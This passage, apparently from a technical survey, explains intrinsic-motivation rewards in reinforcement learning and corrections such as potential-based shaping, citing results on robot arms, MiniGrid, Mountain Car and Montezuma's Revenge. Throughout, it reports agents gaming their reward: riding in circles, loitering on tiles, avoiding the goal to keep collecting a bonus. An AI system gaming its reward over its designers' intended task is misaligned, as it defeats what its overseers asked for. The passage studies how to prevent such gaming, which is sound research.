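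*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested DIAYN, LSD and a third method, DADS, on three simulated tasks with an arm and an object. (The lead author is Seohong Park, not the Park who led the work on FIM.) All three methods learned to vary the arm's own position and ignored the object. This isn't a hack under Lidayan and colleagues' strict definition, because there was no task reward to lose. It still causes a problem later, because a policy that has to move an object can choose only among skills that leave it alone.

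### Measuring distance by difficulty

CSD, the method that Seohong Park and colleagues propose, keeps LSD's reward but replaces the straight-line limit with one that depends on how unusual a transition is:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ Σ_d (s′_d − μ_d(s))² / σ_d(s)²

A density model trained on the robot's current behaviour predicts the mean μ_d and standard deviation σ_d of each feature's next value. The right-hand side is larger for transitions that the current skills are less likely to produce, so those transitions can earn more reward.

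Suppose the model expects a standard deviation of 1 centimetre for the gripper and 0.1 centimetres for the object. A gripper movement 2 centimetres away from the prediction allows a distance of (2/1)² = 4, while an unexpected 1-centimetre push of the object allows (1/0.1)² = 100. If the robot learns to push the object regularly and the object's standard deviation grows to 1 centimetre, the same push allows only (1/1)² = 1, and the robot has to find something harder to do.

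Like FIM's entropy weights, this favours features that rarely change, but it weights them separately in each state. It also discounts noise. The picture on a television that runs by itself has a large standard deviation, so a change in the picture allows only a small distance.

After 80,000 unsupervised episodes, CSD had learned to move the object in various directions in all three tasks. In a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave or lifting a kettle, its 16 skills covered 10 tasks on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and 0 for DADS. The test was lenient, since a task counted if one of 50 attempts with random skills succeeded. As intended, the learned distance for the sliding cabinet was large at around 4,000 episodes and fell once the robot could open it, after which the distances for the kettle and the microwave became large instead.

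Rescaling the features did not produce the same result. Seohong Park and colleagues ran two versions of LSD, dividing each feature by its standard deviation under random behaviour in one and by a running estimate of its change per step in the other. Neither version learned to manipulate objects. The researchers don't isolate the reason, but a single scaling factor per feature applies equally whether the object is out of reach or already in the gripper.

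Giving the older methods information about which features matter helped much more. When their discriminators, or the equivalent parts, received only the object's coordinates, the best of these methods did about as well as CSD did with the full state. CSD also improved with this information. In the pick-and-place task, it then learned to pick up the object in all eight runs, while LSD did so in three and mostly threw the object away in the other five.

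A robot's own position is sometimes hard to change. Seohong Park and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged ant, which can bend its joints easily but has trouble getting anywhere. DIAYN and DADS learned only to strike poses, whereas CSD learned to travel. A rule that excluded the robot's own position, such as the split between internal and external state, would have removed the feature that led the ant to walk.

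CSD has no information about later tasks, so it can only reward difficulty. It would reward moving a heavy, irrelevant crate for as long as the crate was hard to move, though the reward for any one object fades as the robot masters it, which encourages the robot to move on to others. CSD is also weak at learning slow skills because it favors large changes of state.

### Effects that take two arms

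In some tasks, only certain kinds of effects are useful. Twisting the cap off a bottle, for example, takes one hand to hold the base and another to turn the cap. Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior*, reward a pair of robot arms for effects that neither arm could produce alone.

They divide the state into the joint states of arm A, those of arm B, and an environment state s_env that contains the object's pose. Two models, f_A and f_B, each predict what one arm's action does to the environment when the other arm is inactive. Composing them gives the result to expect if the arms acted one after the other:

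f_composed = f_B( f_A(s_env, s_A, a_A), s_B, a_B )

r₁ = ‖ s′_env − f_composed ‖

where s′_env is what really happens. Waving an arm in empty space earns nothing, since the arms' joints aren't part of s_env. Neither does a push that f_A predicts correctly. If the arms lift a heavy bar by 10 centimetres and the composed models predict 2, they earn a reward of 0.08 in metres.

A second version replaces the real outcome with the prediction of a model trained on both arms together:

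r₂ = ‖ f_joint − f_composed ‖

The learning algorithm can differentiate r₂ with respect to the action, so it can calculate which small change to an action would raise the reward, without trying it out.

The experiments used four tasks with two simulated arms: opening a bottle, lifting a slippery ball, turning a corkscrew and lifting a heavy bar. In two other tasks, a pair of ants pushed a block and a pair of players had to share the ball before scoring. Each task gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With either bonus, the agents learned faster than with the task reward alone, in some cases needing a fifth of the experience. The differentiable version did best, but only because of the extra gradient information, and r₁ was better when that information was removed.

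An ordinary surprise bonus, which rewarded errors in the joint model's predictions, made learning worse than no bonus did. Chitnis and colleagues attribute this to agents learning to exploit the joint model instead of working together. Like r₁ and r₂, the surprise bonus counted only the environment state, so leaving out the arms' joints was not enough to prevent the problem. Because no version rewarded the arms for their own movement, the comparison doesn't measure how much leaving out the joints contributed to the success of r₁ and r₂.

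The arms also started with hand-designed skills to choose from, such as grasping, lifting and twisting. In most of the arm tasks, the grasps aimed at points within 10 centimetres of the object's centre along each axis, so even random exploration took place around the object.

The bonus rewards joint effects even when they don't help with the task. Two arms could keep earning it by twisting a cap back and forth for as long as the composed models fail to predict the effect. Without the task reward, the agents cooperated but didn't solve the tasks. The normal setting multiplied the task reward by 10, equivalent to an α of 0.1. In a test on the bar task, the agents began pursuing the task once this multiplier was large enough for success to outweigh the bonus.

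The arms can also earn a bonus for an effect that one arm could produce alone, if that effect is missing from the training data. f_A and f_B each learn from 100,000 steps of random actions. If one arm could tip the bar onto its end but never did so in those steps, f_A would probably fail to predict it, and the pair would receive the bonus.

### Being able to move the object

Seitzer and colleagues reward a robot for reaching situations in which its next action matters to an object, whatever that action turns out to be. Their measure, causal action influence, compares the object's next state under each action with its next state averaged over all actions:

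C(s) = average over actions a of KL( P(object's next state | s, a) ‖ P(object's next state | s) )

KL is the divergence used in the social-influence reward. Suppose the robot has four equally likely actions. If the object is out of reach, all four leave it where it is, so C is 0. If the robot is next to the object, and one action pushes it while the other three don't, C is ¼ · ln 4 + ¾ · ln(4/3), or about 0.56. If the robot is holding the object and each action carries it to a different place, C is ln 4, or about 1.39.

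The score depends on the situation rather than the action, so an arm beside the object earns it even while moving away. Similarly, a soldier in LAIES gets a little credit even when it passes up a shot.

A neural network estimates the probabilities, and the system samples 32 or 64 actions to compute the average. Seitzer and colleagues checked the score against labels based on how far the arm could move in one step. The score's average precision was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Contact data from the simulator reached only 0.77, perhaps because they leave out moments when the arm could have touched the object but didn't. The score was also sometimes wrong, as in one episode when it stayed low while the arm hovered close enough to move the object.

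With this bonus and no task reward, the arm learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. When the researchers added the bonus to a sparse task reward for bringing the object to a target, the robot reached a 60 percent success rate four times faster than without it.

### Keeping the bonus below the goal

Holding an object in the air is useful practice for carrying it to a target, but the agent could also learn to just hold it up instead. Seitzer and colleagues warn that too large a bonus dominates the task reward, which is 0 on each step at the target and −1 on every other step. To prevent this, they cap the influence score at 2 before multiplying it by α, and cap the total reward at 0 so that no state is rewarded more than the target. They describe both limits only in the appendix.

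At α = 0.2, the value used to compare the method with others, the bonus is at most 0.4. A robot that holds the object away from the target gets at best −0.6 per step, so it still gains by delivering the object. At α = 0.5, the full bonus would bring the total to 0 and make holding the object as good as delivering it. The cap on the total allows these rewards to be equal but prevents the reward for holding from being higher.

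The bonus can also change the route at a safe α. Ten steps to the target without any influence give a net penalty of 10, while twelve steps with the full bonus give 12 · 0.6 = 7.2. A robot maximising the sum would take the slower route.

The influence score is a lower bound on one-step empowerment, the measure that favours the responsive display in Viteri and colleagues' example. If the score covered everything within reach, an arm would have the same incentive to play with a display. The arm here lacks that incentive because its score covers only one object, specified by the designer.

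### What the designer has to supply

The methods differ in how much of the answer they receive in advance:

| Method | Which features are robot and which are object? | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| CSD | not needed | a state that lists the object's coordinates |
| Joint effects | needed, for each arm and the environment | practice with each arm alone; hand-designed skills |
| Causal action influence | needed, with one object as the target | a full view of the state |

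CSD needs the least, but its experiments used lists of coordinates in which someone had already separated the object from the arm. It has not been shown to work from camera images. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) falls in between. It divides the state into factors and trains a separate sub-skill to affect each one, so the agent can't vary the arm instead of the object. The method doesn't have to rank the factors, but it needs them as input.

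Specifying the object in the bonus also helped some of the methods Seitzer and colleagues compared against. A bonus for disagreement among predictors did best when it covered only the object's position, although that version also recomputed its bonuses as the model improved. A bonus for information gained about the environment did best when it covered the positions of both the gripper and the object. Excluding the robot entirely is therefore not always best, perhaps because the gripper has to find the object before moving it.

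### A walking robot and a box

*CAIMAN*, from 2025, applies causal action influence to a four-legged robot that pushes a box to a target, in some tasks around walls. It also tests the choice of features unusually directly, by training the robot with two versions of a novelty bonus called random network distillation. When the bonus covered the full state, the robot wandered randomly and showed no meaningful behaviour in any task. When it covered only the box, the method was among the best in tasks without walls and was the only rival to CAIMAN's own method to achieve notable success in tasks with them. Both versions used the same multiplier for the bonus, so a difference in the bonus's size may account for part of the gap.

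Causal influence did even better in the tasks with walls, but it required both a simple formula for how a box moves when the robot walks into it and a network that learned to correct the formula. In those tasks, neither part was enough by itself.

The bonus is small compared with the task reward. Under the published settings, a raw influence score of 0.00015 earns about 0.009 per step, while each step with the box at the target earns 15 or 40. Pushing the box around at that rate for a full 100-step episode would earn less than 1. The trained policies also worked on a real robot with a 5.5-kilogram box without further training, though a motion-capture system had to track the robot and the box.

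### Counting contacts

Robot hands with several fingers allow a more specific bonus. *ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) divides an object's surface into regions and counts how often each finger has touched each region. A contact that has occurred n times before scores 1/√(n + 1), and the system averages the scores over the fingers. A second bonus guides the fingers towards regions they have rarely touched.

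The agent receives either bonus only when it beats the best score so far in the episode. The contact score can't exceed 1, so the total contact bonus per episode can't exceed its multiplier, however often the hand taps the object. Counts carry over between episodes, so the bonus also shrinks during training.

The figures are success rates in simulation, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Average of seven tasks | Lifting a board with two hands | Retrieving an object from a walled space |
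|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 58% | 36% | 0% |
| With novelty of hand–object distance | 54% | 18% | 0% |
| With surprise at contact forces | 56% | 38% | 0% |
| With contact counts | 86% | 80% | 88% |

The distance between hand and object is easy to influence because the robot can change it by moving its hand, without touching anything. A bonus for new distances helped in some tasks, such as freeing an object from a tight row (91 percent compared with 77), but not on average. Checking that a feature involves the object, as distance does, therefore does not rule out features that the robot can change by moving only itself.

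When a task requires the hand to make the same contact repeatedly, a bonus based on contact counts fades unless the object looks different each time. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping separate counts for different object positions and goals. In a test that required pushing a box in one of two opposite directions, this raised the success rate from 18 to 100 percent.

On a real arm and hand, the policy trained with contact counts uncovered the target object in 23 of 30 trials and carried it to the goal in 10. The policy trained on the task reward alone uncovered the object in 11 trials and carried it to the goal in 1. Most of the remaining failures happened after the object was free, when the hand failed to catch and steady it.

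### Learning from contact without paying for it

A robot can also use information about influence without receiving a bonus for it. Seitzer and colleagues used their influence score to decide which past episodes the robot should learn from most often. The robot learned 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than with a standard method of choosing past experience.

Shen and colleagues do something similar for robots that learn to reach many different goals. Their system trains more often on moments when the robot and the object are about a preset contact distance apart. In air hockey on a real robot, this raised the success rate at hitting the puck into a chosen goal from 25 to 60 percent. A person still has to choose the object and the contact distance, but a wrong choice wastes training data instead of rewarding the robot for doing the wrong thing.

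## MiniGrid and Mountain Car: corrections that keep the task's best policy

Feature weights, causal selection and hand-picked features all change what earns an agent its bonus. Designers can also keep the bonus as it is and correct how it is added to the task reward, so that the policy with the highest total return is still the best policy for the task. An agent may then spend time on easily influenced features while it learns, but it ultimately gains nothing by exploiting them.

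### Why a loop earns nothing

The idea comes from hand-designed rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recalls an experiment from 1998 in which an agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and received extra reward for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the extra reward over and over. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell published potential-based shaping, which rules this out. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. The agent then receives the change in potential:

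F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Leaving discounting aside, the rewards over N steps add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

When the shaping rewards along a path are added up, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. A loop starts and ends in the same state, so its shaping rewards total zero. Suppose a light has potential 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Switching it on gives a reward of 1 and switching it off gives −1, whereas a change-based reward gives 1 both times.

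With discounting, the total is γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, but it could still increase the total by ending an episode in a state with high potential. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode prevents this. The total is then −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

Intrinsic rewards rarely have this form. A visit count depends on where the agent has been before, and a curiosity bonus depends on how much the prediction network has learned, so the same step can earn different rewards at different times. A plain change-based reward depends only on two successive states, but it doesn't have this form either, because it depends on the size of the change but not its direction.

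### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert most intrinsic rewards. Let U_t be the discounted sum of all the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then

F_t = U_t − γ · U_{t+1}

which is already a change in potential, with Φ_t = −U_t. Nobody has to know U_t in advance, because the agent receives only the difference.

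The end of the episode again needs separate treatment. The best policies stay the same if the expected value of

γ^(N−t) · Φ_N − Φ_t

does not depend on the action at step t, for every t. Forbes and colleagues meet this boundary condition by setting the final potential to −U_0/γ^N. What remains of the expression is then minus the bonus from before step t, which the present action can't affect. In practice, the agent collects its bonus as usual until the last step and then repays all of it at once, with an increase that offsets the discounting. They call this potential-based intrinsic motivation.

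In their later and longer paper, Forbes and colleagues let the designer choose when the agent repays. Generalized Reward Matching uses a function m(t, i), the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t:

F′_t = F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) · F_i · m(t, i), summed over the steps i up to t

The method subtracts each bonus in shares that must add up to 1, and it can't subtract any share before the agent receives the bonus. A simple version subtracts each bonus after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. If D = 0, the subtraction cancels the bonus immediately, and if D is as long as the episode, the method becomes potential-based intrinsic motivation. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward that meets the boundary condition has an equivalent in this scheme.

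Suppose an episode lasts five steps, γ is 0.9, and an agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps by walking about before it stands still:

| Repayment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| After one step | 1 | −0.11 | −1.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.90 | 0 |

Either schedule removes the conflict in the room where standing on a plate for 50 of 100 steps opens a door for a reward of 10. If the schedule subtracts the bonus at the end and there is no discounting, an agent that paces all the time gains α on each of the first 99 steps and loses 99α on the last. An agent that opens the door also loses its bonus but keeps the reward of 10, so opening the door is the better plan at every α.

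The proof requires that the bonus at a given step not depend on the agent's later actions. Curiosity and random network distillation meet this requirement, but Forbes and colleagues exclude empowerment, whose bonus depends partly on what the agent could do next.

### Loitering on the way to the key

Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on the key-and-door map DoorKey-8x8, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. The agent also received a bonus of α/n on its nth visit to a tile in an episode, with visits counted separately with and without the key.

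This bonus can make waiting worthwhile. At a discount factor of 0.995, a wasted step reduces the value of the goal by about 0.005. On a tile that the agent has just entered for the first time, the same step adds a bonus of α/2, which is 0.0125 if α is 0.025. Waiting increases the agent's return until it has spent four steps on the tile. In the mildest setting that Forbes and colleagues tried, with α at 0.005 and a discount factor of 0.99, a wasted step reduces the value of the goal by 0.01 and adds a bonus of at most 0.0025.

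The table shows the results for the setting with the strongest temptation. Episodes end after 640 steps.

| Bonus | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps until then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | did not learn |
| Uncorrected | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Repaid at the end | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| Repaid after 1 step | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

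The corrected agents learned faster and took shorter routes. Each row apparently comes from a single learner that gathered experience in 16 copies of the map, so another training run could change the order of the faster methods.

Agents that lost the bonus at the end of the episode took about 13 more steps than those that lost it sooner, although both corrections are guaranteed to keep the task's best policy. The penalty comes so long after the loitering that the agent is slow to connect the two. Subtracting the bonus after one step makes the connection obvious, but the agent may then learn to ignore the bonus before it has found the goal. The ten-step delay was the most reliable compromise across the settings.

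The corrected rows in the table subtract the running average of the bonus from each step's bonus. Without this subtraction, agents whose accumulated bonus was taken back at the end of the episode did not learn the task at all (634.7 steps). Exploration bonuses are nearly always positive, so the final step brings a large penalty even when it reaches the goal. Forbes and colleagues suggest that agents first learn to treat states reached late in the episode as bad and must later unlearn this.

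### How a bonus changes play

The return shows whether an agent completes its task, but not what it does on the way. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also recorded where agents went. They used five MiniGrid maps. Agents could usually learn four of these without a bonus, which provided a baseline for comparison. The study tested three intrinsic rewards: a visit-count bonus (state count), the curiosity bonus for prediction errors, and a bonus for randomness in the agent's choice of actions (maximum entropy). Each was tested with and without Generalized Reward Matching, in ten runs per map.

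The researchers measured the share of tiles that agents visited during training and drew heatmaps of their positions early in training and at the end. They also calculated a policy divergence. Each trained agent played for 5,000 steps on ten layouts of a map, and its visits to each tile were compared with those of an agent trained without a bonus:

divergence = (1/5000) · Σ |visits with bonus − visits without bonus|, summed over the tiles

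The result is 0 if both agents divide their time among the tiles in the same way and 2 if they never use the same tile. In the table, the number after the arrow is the divergence with the correction:

| Reward | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
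| Curiosity | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

The correction brought play closer to the baseline in only five of the twelve cases. But a low divergence from the baseline isn't always good, because the baseline agents, which had no bonus, failed in two of ten runs on DoorKey-8x8 and in two of ten with the coloured doors. Judging whether a difference was an improvement requires the heatmaps and returns.

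The bonuses distracted agents most clearly in the map with four connected rooms, where the agent has to search for the goal. Almost every bonus lowered the average task reward there. Agents with the entropy reward spent too much time in their starting room. With the correction, they went to the goal's room more often, and their task reward no longer fell below the baseline. The correction also brought the curiosity agents' main routes closer to the baseline's. But it made state-count agents worse, and they rarely went near the goal on the layout shown in the heatmaps.

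In the coloured-doors task, an agent has to open the red door and then the blue one. Agents with the entropy reward learned to reach the red door but appeared to ignore the blue one. With the correction, they opened both, but they moved erratically and learned a near-optimal policy in only seven of ten runs. Agents with the state-count reward learned the task in all ten runs without the correction and in seven with it.

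On DoorKey-8x8, agents with any of the three bonuses usually found the goal earlier than the baseline, but the correction delayed this discovery. At the end of training, uncorrected state-count and entropy agents still wandered along the walls, which Villalobos-Arias and colleagues regard as a possible sign of reward hacking. With the correction, both took more direct routes to the key. Curiosity agents, however, visited the edges more often with the correction than without it. On the larger version of this map, only state-count agents learned the task, in four of ten runs without the correction and six with it.

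The tuning complicates these comparisons. In the four-room map, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used an intrinsic reward scale of 1 for state count and 0.05 for its corrected version, so some of the difference between the two may come from the size of the bonus.

The heatmaps also don't show whether an agent is hacking the reward or hasn't finished learning. If the guarantee holds, a corrected agent that wanders along the walls isn't maximising the combined reward, so it hasn't finished learning and, by the strict definition of Lidayan and colleagues, hasn't hacked the reward. Multiplying the training settings gives about 2 million frames per run, though the paper also gives totals of 10 and 20 million. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that in runs this short, a guarantee about the best policy may not determine how an agent plays.

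### Paying for knowledge only once

Lidayan and colleagues object to making an agent repay its bonus at the end of an episode. If the bonus was for learning something, that knowledge is still valuable in the next episode. Their alternative uses a potential that depends on the whole training history h, including earlier episodes:

F = γ · φ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

The underlying theory treats learning as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Each state consists of the agent's situation and everything it has observed so far. The value of a state has two parts: the reward the agent could expect from its situation without having learned anything, and the reward its knowledge adds. A good potential estimates one or both parts.

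For an agent learning a single task, the potential must never fall during training and must have an upper limit. Lidayan and colleagues prove that under these conditions, for any positive margin ε, the policy that maximises the combined return is within ε of the best possible task return after some point in training. This is because the potential can rise by ε or more only a finite number of times. After the last such rise, no policy can gain more than ε from the bonus.

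They illustrate this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 per pull. For one group of agents, the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, which can't exceed 100. This encouraged the agents to try more levers, and they still settled on the right one. Another group received a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls. Pulling the right lever every time gives 10 per pull and no bonus. Pulling it nine times out of ten gives an average of 9 from the lever and, with natural logarithms, a bonus of about 3.3, so agents get more combined reward by giving up some of the task reward. These agents kept switching between the right lever and others.

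In Mountain Car, a more realistic test, the car has to build up speed by first climbing the slope opposite the goal. Each step costs 1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues used the car's distance from the bottom of the valley in three ways, with ten runs each:

| Bonus | Effect |
|---|---|
| The current distance, at every step | The car climbed further early in training but later avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus |
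| The change in current distance, as in ordinary potential-based shaping | The best policy stayed the same, but learning was no faster |
| The change in the greatest distance reached in training, smoothed over time | The car climbed further early on and learned to reach the goal sooner, without hacking |

The car's position is the easily influenced feature here, and it produced a hack, a harmless but useless bonus, or a helpful bonus, depending on how it entered the reward. The ordinary shaping reward probably failed because the car has to roll back down to gain speed, and every descent cancels the reward for the climb. A potential based on the greatest distance so far doesn't fall when the car rolls back. It rises only when the car goes further than before, so rocking between two familiar heights earns nothing extra.

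In the room with the plate, the potential could be the number of different objects the agent has ever changed. The light switch and the door would each raise this number only once during training. Toggling the light for 100 steps would bring no lasting advantage, but the potential would give the agent no reason to go to the plate before the switch.

Intrinsic rewards such as prediction error and the entropy of the agent's choices fit the conditions poorly because they rise and fall during training. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting curiosity into two potentials. One is the prediction error of a model that stays fixed during each episode, which works like ordinary shaping. The other is the best accuracy the learning model has achieved on a fixed set of examples. A television showing random pictures can't raise that accuracy indefinitely, so the agent has no lasting reason to watch it.

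The conditions are unnecessary when the system is learning how to learn across a family of tasks and only the outer learning process receives the bonus. In that setting, a bonus based on any potential over the history preserves the best strategy, and no other kind of bonus always does. Lidayan and colleagues tested this with pairs of slot machines, one paying out 10 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, with ten pulls per pair. A direct bonus for pulling the first machine that had paid out produced strategies that stayed with that machine too long. Using the number of those pulls as a potential sped up learning, and the strategies still became optimal.

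The theorem for a single task does not establish when the safe period begins. An agent could go millions of steps without raising the potential and then discover something that raises it sharply.

### Montezuma's Revenge tests the guarantee

In the small MiniGrid maps, an agent can find the goal by luck. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the existing corrections on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, using random network distillation as the bonus. None did better than the uncorrected bonus.

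Agents whose bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode never scored a point, though Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once. They failed because the final penalty is increased to offset discounting. With a bonus of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is about 170 after 100 steps and about 2.3 million after 1,000. Episodes in this game can be very long, and the penalty overwhelmed everything else the agents could learn from. Subtracting each bonus sooner worked better, and a one-step delay worked best, but over ten runs each, the one-step versions still scored significantly lower than the uncorrected bonus.

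A third method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, steadily reduces the bonus to zero. In this experiment, the bonus reached zero halfway through training, and only the task reward counted after that. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The bonus gave the agents an incentive to hack, but they still needed it to perform well.

Forbes and colleagues therefore proposed a correction that leaves the bonus in place unless it would change which actions look good. The system separately estimates the task reward and the bonus that each action will bring. Suppose the current policy would bring an estimated 6 from the task and 1 from the bonus, while some action would bring 5 and 3. The action is worse for the task but has a higher total, 8 rather than 7, so the system lowers its bonus by slightly more than 1. If an action is at least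 as good for the task as the current policy but has a lower total, the system raises its bonus to make up the difference.

This correction needs good estimates of the task reward, which agents lack early in training. Before the first success, every action has a task value of zero, so the formula would raise every below-average bonus to the average, which weakens the guidance. The version that performed best left the bonus uncorrected at first and phased in the correction during training. It was also the one that Forbes and colleagues found significantly better than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). Its guarantee assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that settles only on stable policies.

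Bahrpeyma identifies a wider gap between the proofs and practice. The classical result assumes a fixed potential, while many current methods revise the bonus as the agent learns. Later proofs allow the potential to change, but they give little guidance on how a changing bonus interacts with neural networks, value estimates built on other estimates, or stored experience from earlier in training.

### When the best bonus collector learns too little

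These corrections all resolve a conflict between the bonus and the task, but they can't make the bonus lead to useful experience. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues studied whether an intrinsic reward does lead to useful experience by removing the task and working out what an agent would learn if it maximised that reward perfectly.

Under their criterion, policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone could use A's record of actions and observations to produce records that are statistically the same as B's. This must hold in every world the agent might be in, to any desired accuracy, given enough time.

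The test case is their alarm machine, where an agent chooses between an inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and an active display. The record of an agent that inspects can replace the record of one that chooses the display, because anyone can simulate the display's known random rule and both agents can hear the alarm. The replacement doesn't work the other way, because the alarm might still ring after any period of silence. In the worst case, an agent that skipped the inspection can do no better than a coin flip at guessing whether the alarm will ever ring.

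| Intrinsic reward | How the rewards are added up | Policies with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | over 64 steps or more | skip the inspection |
| Prediction error (surprise) | with any discount factor below 1 | skip the inspection |
| Empowerment | discounted, or as a long-run average | skip the inspection |
| Information gain | discounted, or over a limited time | inspect |
| Information gain | without discounting, over unlimited time | all policies tie |

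The display is easy to influence and keeps producing varied outputs, so the first three rewards favour it even though the agent has nothing to learn from it. Information gain measures how much more certain the agent becomes about the world, so the display earns no reward. Information gain still doesn't favour inspection when time is unlimited. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm. An agent that inspects resolves 1 bit immediately and the rest by listening. An agent that only listens also gains 2 bits on average in the end, because an alarm that has stayed silent for long enough will almost certainly never ring.

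Learning in several steps can also inflate a reward for changes in belief. In another example, an agent can either learn four random bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities, learning all four at once earns 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Learning three bits separately earns 1 for each, or 3 in total, so the agent gets more reward for learning less. This resembles a change-based reward that is higher for many small movements than for one important one. Information gain ranks the two options correctly, giving 4 bits for learning everything and 3 for learning three of the bits.

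Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain leads to the best exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite, the agent initially gives each of them a nonzero probability, and rewards are added up without discounting. Under these conditions, if some policy can gather everything that any other policy could, then the policies that maximise information gain are exactly the ones that do so. The alarm machine violates the first condition because the alarm could ring after any number of steps.

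They also construct a score that ranks the better explorer higher in every case, with no limit on the number of worlds. It directly measures how well an agent's record can reproduce the records of other policies, but no algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy. They tested a simplified version on 22 small sets of worlds, planning three steps ahead and then measuring how well the resulting records could reproduce four-step ones. The simplified score did better than a close relative of information gain in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. The planner knew the rules of every possible world in advance, so the study didn't test whether an agent could learn to explore this way from its own experience.
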